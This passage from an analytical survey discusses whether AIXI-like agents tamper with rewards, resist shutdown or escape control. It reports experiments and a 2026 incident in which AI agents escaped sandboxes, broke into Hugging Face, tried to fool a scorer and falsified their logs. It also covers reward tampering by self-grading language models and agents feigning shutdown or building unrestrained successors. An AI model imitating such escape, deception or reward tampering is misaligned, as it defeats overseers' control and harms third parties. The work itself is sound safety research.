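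A large $L$ also weakens the regret theorem, whose constant grows with the square of $L$. With the numbers above and a single mentor, the theorem's bound on the average squared shortfall drops below 1 only after about $3\times10^{43}$ steps. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about the agent's performance before then. Ebtekar and Cohen prove both safety and good performance, but for realistic events the two results seem to apply on very different timescales. They say experiments will have to show whether a useful compromise exists.

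### Good novelties, fallible mentors and successors

The agent is incomputable because it uses the universal prior. Cohen and Hutter's approach of considering only events that a program can detect quickly would make the agent computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate the universal prior well enough for developers to adapt existing training methods.

A second limitation is that the agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. If the first cure for a disease is a simple enough event and no mentor can achieve it, the agent won't either. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, provided someone could verify that those mentors were safe. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same problem, and it is hard to see how a rule that contains no information about the designer's values could avoid it.

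The mentors must also be safe when they take over, even in situations they may never have got into themselves. Suppose a warehouse robot stacks boxes a little higher each day. No single box is a novelty, but by the time the robot hands over control, its mentor may have to deal with a stack that is about to fall. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe after inheriting the results of other policies' actions.

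Like the interruptible agents discussed earlier, the optimiser plans as if nobody will ever take over from it. An agent that ignores its off switch may still learn that people expect the switch to work and would scrap a machine that kept running. It might then pretend to shut down whenever someone pressed the switch. It could lose reward by pretending, which would give it a reason to seek power over the people who might press the switch. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own low expectations trigger the handover, without a person having to notice a problem and press a button.

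But the handover affects only the original agent. If the optimiser has built a successor without the same restraints, the mentor may be unable to stop it after taking over. The safety theorem would rule this out if building such a successor were a simple enough event and no mentor had ever caused it. That protection seems weakest where mentors routinely write and run software, because the optimiser could then start one more program without doing anything obviously new.

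## What changes when the agent is part of its own environment?

An agent could escape its restraints by building a successor. A real robot could also damage or rewrite the program it is running. AIXI can't represent that possibility, because nothing in its environment can hurt it, just as nothing in a video game can hurt the player. *Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", because the theory treats them as made of different stuff from the world they act on. An embedded agent runs on a computer inside its environment, so events there can change or destroy it.

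### What AIXI can't foresee

AIXI has no hypothesis about where its actions come from, so when it plans, it assumes it will choose the best available action at every later step, whatever happens to its computer.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 per step and could earn 0.7 by working faster. The extra heat would ruin its processor after 100 steps, and from then on it would act at random and earn 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, working faster gives a discounted average of 0.48 per step. An AIXI that had a perfect model of the warehouse but had never overheated would estimate 0.70, so it would work faster and ruin its processor.

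The same limitation affects how AIXI reasons about tampering. The reward receiver is part of the physical world, so AIXI can work out how to rewire it, but it can't foresee that the rewiring might damage its own reasoning. Hutter expected long-term consequences to deter AIXI from tampering. AIXI can take some of these into account, such as a flat battery, but not a gradual loss of judgement.

### Could experience teach it enough?

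Critics call this the anvil problem, because a robot controlled by something like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Defenders reply that people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and still looked after their bodies.

Pain protects people, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot controlled by AIXI an equivalent by lowering its reward whenever something threatens its computer. AIXI would then learn to avoid those situations without understanding why. But this works only for dangers the engineers thought of, and a robot that can tamper with its reward can also remove the penalty.

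Another proposal is to let the agent learn from harmless interference. Engineers briefly disturb its processor so that its arm moves the wrong way. Standard AIXI treats the wrong movement as an action it took and learns nothing about its processor. A modified AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what its body did. It can then learn that disturbing the processor makes the arm depart from its choices, and infer that crushing the processor would permanently stop the arm from following them.

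If the interference follows a computable rule and affects only the actions, the modified agent provably does as well as an ordinary AIXI would in a game with an unreliable controller. The proof assumes that the agent always works out its intended action perfectly, which no real computer could do. It also doesn't cover damage to the agent's memory of what it has seen. A real approximation of the agent that got a faster processor might look back at its earlier, worse choices and mistake them for interference. It could then conclude that more computing power prevents interference, and start seeking more of it. Nobody has established whether this would happen.

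### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the whole agent inside the environment, in two stages.

A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory where the environment can read and overwrite them. At each step, its current program proposes a program for the next step, and the environment determines which one runs. Such an agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. This ability helps it protect itself, but it may also have a reason to prevent the changes to its program that it foresees.

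If the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, some environment detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

A space-embedded agent still does its thinking on a separate computer with unlimited power. The environment itself computes a *space-time-embedded* agent, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as its surroundings provide. The designer writes an initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits, and the environment does the rest. The best initial program is

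$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces this content from the earlier contents. The utility function $u$ scores the contents so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. This equation has a single $\max$ at the front, rather than one for every future action as in AIXI's equation, because the only choice left is the designer's.

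Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells and gets a utility of 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. The agent may also drift from its original square, and its boundary with the environment may disappear.

The agent gains nothing by editing its own goal, because $u$ belongs to the designer and is not part of the world. But this doesn't help if $u$ scores the wrong thing. Preserving a heart's pattern is very similar to keeping a memory cell at full reward. In both cases, the best program protects the relevant cells from everything else, including people.

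Orseau and Ring prove no safety result, and they admit that we know little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter think Orseau and Ring's model captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

### Six places to tamper

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) study agents whose actions can affect some of their own internal parts. They use causal influence diagrams to identify six points where such an agent could tamper.

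| Where it tampers | What it does | When it has a reason to | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replaces each reward with the maximum | In every design | Yes |
| Reward function | Makes every state earn the maximum | When it can reach the function | Yes |
| Observation signal | Replaces what it sees with the most rewarding sight | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation function | Makes every state look like the most rewarding one | When reward depends on observations | Yes |
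| Belief | Writes the most rewarding belief into its memory | Possibly when reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief update | Makes all evidence support that belief | Possibly when reward depends on beliefs | No |

Majha and colleagues extended the AIXIjs demonstration, which already covered the reward signal. An approximation of AIXI moved around grids of between 7 × 7 and 20 × 20 tiles, looking for a tile that dispensed rewards, and one other tile let it tamper. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. The agent knew the layout from the start except for the dispenser's location, so the experiments mainly test whether an agent will use a chance to tamper, not whether it will discover one.

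The two untested points matter most for Hibbard's proposal to reward an agent for what it believes about the world. Suppose a robot's reward is its confidence that the kitchen is clean. Cleaning takes ten steps and makes it 90 per cent confident, while editing its memory takes one step and makes it certain. With a discount factor of 0.99, cleaning is worth 0.81 and editing 0.99 if the robot counts the reward its future beliefs will produce. If it instead evaluates the future using its current predictions about the kitchen, editing is worth nothing, because it knows the kitchen will stay dirty. Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have any incentive to tamper with them.

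They also propose defining wireheading by whether an agent behaves differently from a dualistic one because it has access to its own parts. They acknowledge that, by this definition, an agent that corrected a designer's mistake in its reward function would also be wireheading.

### Learning to predict one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to embed AIXI. Standard AIXI predicts its observations and rewards but takes its own actions as given. *Joint AIXI* applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so it expects the same laws to explain all three. Its own actions therefore become evidence, and a hypothesis gains weight by predicting them as well as the observations and rewards.

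They analyse joint AIXI in a simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, the probability it assigns to the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.

Suppose that amount is 10 per cent. After 50 such steps, the probability it has given to the whole run of correct rewards is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and this keeps falling towards zero with more such steps. Standard AIXI can't do this badly, because if it starts by giving the copying rule 1 per cent of its belief, the probability it gives to the whole run never drops below 1 per cent.

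A hypothesis about the rewards can be wrong and still gain weight by predicting the actions well. For example, one hypothesis gives each correct action a probability of 0.5 and the matching reward a probability of 1, so each correct pair gets 0.5. Another gives the action 0.9 and the matching reward only 0.6, so each pair gets 0.54. After 100 steps, the second has gained about 2,200 times as much weight as the first. A hypothesis that combined the first's reward predictions with the second's action predictions would gain more weight than either. But joint AIXI considers only hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, and the combination may not be one of them.

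No algorithm can produce the action sequences in the proof. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything about them, so Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions. In practice joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. If it always output 1, which earns the most, its history would be an endless row of ones, which it would easily learn to predict. So the theorem leaves open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

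Scaling up the predictions to remove the missing probability solves part of the problem. The normalised predictor eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Normalising may also make the agent less cautious, because the agent then ignores any chance of death that the missing probability represents.

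### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses can't include a world that contains AIXI. In such a world, its beliefs would lack a *grain of truth*, meaning they would give zero weight to the world it is actually in.

In 2015, MIRI researchers addressed this with *reflective AIXI*, which uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will probably output 1, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include agents like itself, and there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's.

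Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program could approach its answers through successive guesses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think reflective AIXI suggests a way to approximate AIXI. The main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. These results concern what the agent can compute and learn, and do not show that it would leave its reward alone or accept shutdown.

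*Self-AIXI*, which Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has beliefs $\zeta$ about how it will act and $\xi$ about its environment, and after a history $h$ it takes the action

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a')$$

where $Q$ is the value of taking $a'$ now and then behaving as it expects itself to behave. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes this as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without an exhaustive search. It also lets the agent allow for its own weaknesses. If the warehouse robot has acted badly after overheating before, Self-AIXI can expect to do so again, whereas AIXI would still assume perfect choices.

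Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth about its own policy as well as its environment. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor use reflective oracles to provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). But Kim and Lee point out that the original proof that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally relies on unjustified assumptions. They make the agent act at random with a small probability at each step, and prove that its value eventually comes close to the best possible. They prove the same for their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future reward without a model of the world.

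Coming close to the best possible value doesn't make these agents safe. For AIQI to come within 0.1 of the best value with a discount factor of 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem requires it to explore on at most one step in 10,000. If it explores that often and has ten actions, one of which is always fatal, its chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.005 per cent. Falling into such a trap doesn't violate the optimality criterion, as is also true for other asymptotically optimal agents. Kim and Lee hope that AIQI will help clarify which parts of the theory matter for safety.

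### Agents that learn about themselves from others

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment. If it watched an identical robot overheat and break down, it would learn nothing about how it would behave after overheating.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole *universes*, each containing the agent and its surroundings. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity makes the agent expect others to resemble it. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

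The agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent always defects, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An agent that thinks its copy will match its choice with probability $p$ expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above about 71 per cent.

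Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a state where each one does nearly as well as it can, given its beliefs about itself and the others. This result is about how the agents play against each other, and it doesn't rule out that they will tamper with their rewards or resist shutdown.

Cooperation between similar agents could even make them harder to control. The AI guards in Cohen's argument had no clear reason to believe a stronger agent that promised them maximum reward. But a guard that is a copy of the agent and reasons in this way could believe the promise if it would keep such a promise itself.

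## Do these results apply to AI systems that have been built?

AIXI is defined as an agent that always takes the action with the most expected reward. Developers don't write such a rule into a language model. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until the network predicts text well or earns more reward. The theorems apply to a trained network only to the extent that its beliefs and goals resemble those of a universal agent. So far, the case for a resemblance is stronger for beliefs than for goals.

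### A preference for simple explanations

Ebtekar and Cohen regard AIXI as an idealised version of a bias towards simplicity in large neural networks, and cite three papers from 2024 and 2025 as support. In one, Chris Mingard and colleagues argue that deep networks have a built-in Occam's razor. In another, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues study typical networks with random weights that happen to fit the data.

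Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour may have far more of them than complicated behaviour. Suppose two rules fit the training data equally well, but 1,024 times as many settings produce the simpler one. A network drawn at random from the settings that produce either rule would follow the simpler one 99.9 per cent of the time. The universal prior would give the same odds if the more complicated rule took ten more bits to describe.

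If networks approximate the universal prior, some results about the prior may carry over. The Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious because it can't rule out that something simple and new will change everything, and a network with a similar bias toward simplicity might not rule it out either. Other results seem less likely to carry over. For example, a network does a limited amount of computation for each output, so it probably can't run a hypothesis in which a simulated civilisation manipulates its predictions.

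A preference for simple explanations doesn't give a network a goal. A weather model could assign the same probabilities to tomorrow's rain as AIXI does without seeking any reward. AIXI tampers with its reward because it uses its beliefs to search for the plan that brings the most reward, so the results about tampering apply to a trained network only if training produces something like that search.

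### Does training on reward produce a reward seeker?

One argument that these results apply to systems that have been built is based on selection. On the podcast Hear This Idea, an interviewer imagined training many slightly different versions of the video game character Mario and repeatedly shifting them towards whichever version scored highest. None of them begins with any idea of reward. After enough rounds, the best ones will probably watch the few pixels that display the score and act to increase the number.

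Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects this kind of argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce such agents.

His argument starts with what a reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. The training algorithm makes the decisions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. Those decisions were about rubbish, so training strengthens habits such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot was already having them and they contributed to what it did.

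Later, the robot may learn that the button changes its habits. It can work out that if it pressed the button, it would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. It also has a reason to refuse, because it can foresee that it would stop tidying if it came to care only about the button. The realistic chess agent left its utility function alone for the same reason.

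What the robot learns depends heavily on what it tries during training. Suppose tidying earns a reward of 0.6, pressing the button earns 1, and the untrained robot presses the button in one episode in a billion. Over a million episodes, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever pressing it. If it never does, the higher reward never affects its weights. A planner such as AIXI, with an accurate model of the room, could compare the two rewards and go straight to the button without ever having pressed it. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards the agent receives and don't plan with a model of the world.

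Theorems show that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if those theorems applied to people, anyone's learning process could force them to become a drug addict. The high reward of a drug on the other side of the world would raise the estimated value of every step toward it, until the person set off to get it. The theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter reached a similar conclusion about asymptotically optimal agents.

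Turner also thinks the argument from selection would support too many conclusions, some of them false. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. And if a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, and writes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. "Always" is too strong, since an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might do nothing at all. But he mainly argues that AIXI has little practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method that makes systems more like AIXI as they improve.

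Even if Turner is right, people could still lose control of such a robot. In a footnote to the essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope says that the robot would probably seek control of the button anyway, so that no one could change its values and stop it from tidying.

### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and asking what an agent has to observe. In one of his examples, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only if it treats something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with whatever it observes. His other example, from the podcast Hear This Idea, is an assistant that judges its success by whether its user says things like "perfect, that's great". That assistant would have a reason to interfere with what its microphone picks up.

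This answers the point about red objects well if an agent has many different tasks. Across 1,000 tasks with different goals, a habit of going to red objects might help in one, but a habit of finding out how each task is scored would help in all of them. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks may reinforce thinking about reward, but adds that such a range selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what is rewarded.

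For narrow tasks, Cohen thinks the disagreement is mostly about words. Others say that a chess program just wants to win, while he would say that it is convinced its reward comes from winning. He prefers his version because it shows that this safe outcome depends on an enormous built-in bias towards one explanation of the reward. Designers can then look for ways to create that bias, or notice when a system lacks it.

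He also finds the comparison with evolution unconvincing, calling evolution a slow and fairly dumb optimiser that is still changing us. Evolution can select a change only through its effect on how many descendants real people have. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to respond to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on simulated situations, including ones as new as sperm banks, before they became common. This reply works best for algorithms that train on simulated experience, which are not the ones Turner had in mind.

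The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Turner describes agents that repeat what training has strengthened, while Cohen describes agents that form hypotheses about their goal and test them. Language models don't fit neatly into either group. They first learn to predict text, much of it about rewards, cheating and AI, so a thought like "this will raise my score" doesn't have to arise by chance before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he did then, partly because of this early training on text, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

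### Small agents and self-grading language models

The experiments closest to the theory use small approximations of AIXI. In 2017, John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter published a survey of universal agents that included experiments. Majha and colleagues' agents consistently tampered if they planned far enough ahead. These programs search for the plan with the most reward, as AIXI does, so the experiments confirm that the theory works on a small scale but provide no evidence about what training does to a neural network.

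Trained networks can learn to tamper too, if they come across a way to do it, as Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting agents did. This result is compatible with Turner's account, because tampering earned reward during training and so became a habit.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned milder forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained versions of the company's model Claude on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. The models rewrote that code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. The result shows that milder cheating can generalise to reward tampering, but that it rarely did so, even after training designed to encourage it.

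Since then, developers have seen reward misspecification much more often than reward tampering. For example, a model asked to write a program may hard-code the answers that the tests expect. It gets the reward without doing the work, but it doesn't change the tests. An agent that cares only about reward would behave this way, and so would one that has learned that passing tests is what matters.

The 2025 study *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, made tampering as easy as possible. It used two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and one of three reward schemes:

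- In the control condition, an outside measure of quality determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

A model that grades itself gives up nothing by tampering, unlike the robot that had to spend ten steps rewiring its receiver. Africa and Ting prove that, in that case, the best policy at every discount factor is for the model to give itself full marks, even if it cares only about the next reward.

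The comparison distinguishes a rise in grades from a decline in the work itself. When Llama graded its own article summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for both in the control condition. It had mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right, so a model can learn to cheat and still do the task.

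On summaries, models in the honest condition gave themselves an average grade about 0.55 above their accuracy, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Control over the reward explains the difference of 0.37. The rest may be overconfidence, but it could also come from how accuracy was measured. ROUGE, a standard score, compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. On the arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models in the honest condition barely inflated their grades or graded themselves too low.

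This study used REINFORCE, one of the model-free methods to which Turner limits his essay. The models still learned to control their own reward, because they would occasionally write a high grade anyway, and training reinforced every high grade. The robot that presses its button once in a billion episodes has almost no chance to learn this way. The experiment shows that training can teach models to tamper with their reward when they are likely to do it by chance. It doesn't test whether they would take extra steps to get reward in a new situation.

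### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI said the model behind most of this activity came from reinforcement learning runs for research models it didn't intend to release.

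Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

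The agents had worked out how to produce the answers they were supposed to find within hours of making contact. Agents aiming only to produce those answers could have stopped there. But these agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and reject any that came from cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on that check. They spent days trying to mislead the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the agents in METR's records falsified parts of the log of their own actions.

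This is some of the best evidence so far that a trained system can pursue a score separately from what the score is meant to measure. However, several details make the agents look less like AIXI. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own result but would give the others useful information. Often they had little to lose, because their time was nearly up or they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. In those cases, an agent that cared only about its own score would have been indifferent about volunteering. METR found that these agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and gave that as one reason they joined the attack even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task.

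They were also careful about the record of their actions but made little effort to hide their private reasoning, which a scorer with full access could have read. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned in training that they didn't need to hide it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, they were following a habit from training, as Turner would expect. A planner like AIXI would instead have considered every way the scorer might catch it.

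The incident also lacks the choice that Turner's definition requires. Most of the agents that started cheating had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they could only cheat or fail. Nobody saw them reject an honest solution for a dishonest one with a better score. In a report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident partly to persistence. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning.

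One common explanation is that the agents were "score-seeking". A commenter on an analysis published by Redwood Research finds this plausible but objects that the motive was inferred from behaviour, not observed directly. The commenter also considers the steps from score-seeking to a takeover coherent, but says this incident doesn't establish them. That seems right, since METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyse the records. A direct test would let similar agents choose between solving a task for no credit and getting credit for a task they hadn't solved, in many settings unlike their training.

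### Can tests show that an agent is safe?

Any such test assumes that the agent will behave in the test as it would elsewhere. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. They think that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, whether or not developers trained them with reinforcement learning, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this incentive.

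The robot that worked honestly for 100 steps before tampering illustrates the difficulty of testing. It has no reason to reveal itself unless a test gives it a real chance to seize control, and a test that does so may itself cause a disaster.

Suppose that, before any tests, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous agent can always recognise a test, it passes every time, and after 300 passes the chance is still 10 per cent. But if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity 1 per cent of the time, it has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 300. Passing all 300 would then lower the chance that the agent is dangerous to about 0.5 per cent. The argument that tests cannot expose a dangerous agent is therefore much stronger for a nearly perfect planner than for today's systems, which make more mistakes.

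The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. It happened during an evaluation that did real damage to another company. But the evaluation also exposed the agents' behaviour. In the cases METR saw, the agents that falsified their logs wrote about fooling only the automatic scorer, not people. A more capable agent might not leave such a record, and its developers would see only a series of passed tests.

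*Regulating advanced artificial agents* therefore proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Turner's argument is not enough to defeat this proposal, because an agent that plans far ahead to keep a room tidy may resist control as firmly as one that plans for reward. A better objection is that a trained network may not plan consistently for any distant goal, in which case it lacks the incentive the article describes. Regulators would have to decide which systems plan this way, and if tests can't reveal an agent's intentions, they may not reveal all its abilities either.

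Evidence can also come from sources other than tests of behaviour. METR learned a good deal from the agents' private reasoning that their actions alone wouldn't have shown, although this works only as long as agents reason openly. A proof about an agent's design would also be evidence. The Golden Handcuffs agent plans far ahead and has a safety theorem, but a ban on all capable long-term planners would cover it too. We would lose little by banning it for now, because nobody has a practical version.

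*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds the case against building long-term planning agents compelling, but argues for rules based on how far a system operates on its own. It is easier for an inspector to check how many steps a system takes without human approval than how far ahead it plans. The paper also notes that advanced agents may keep learning after deployment, for instance by training themselves to carry out plans that once took deliberate reasoning. Even a perfect test before deployment would then apply only to an earlier version of the agent.
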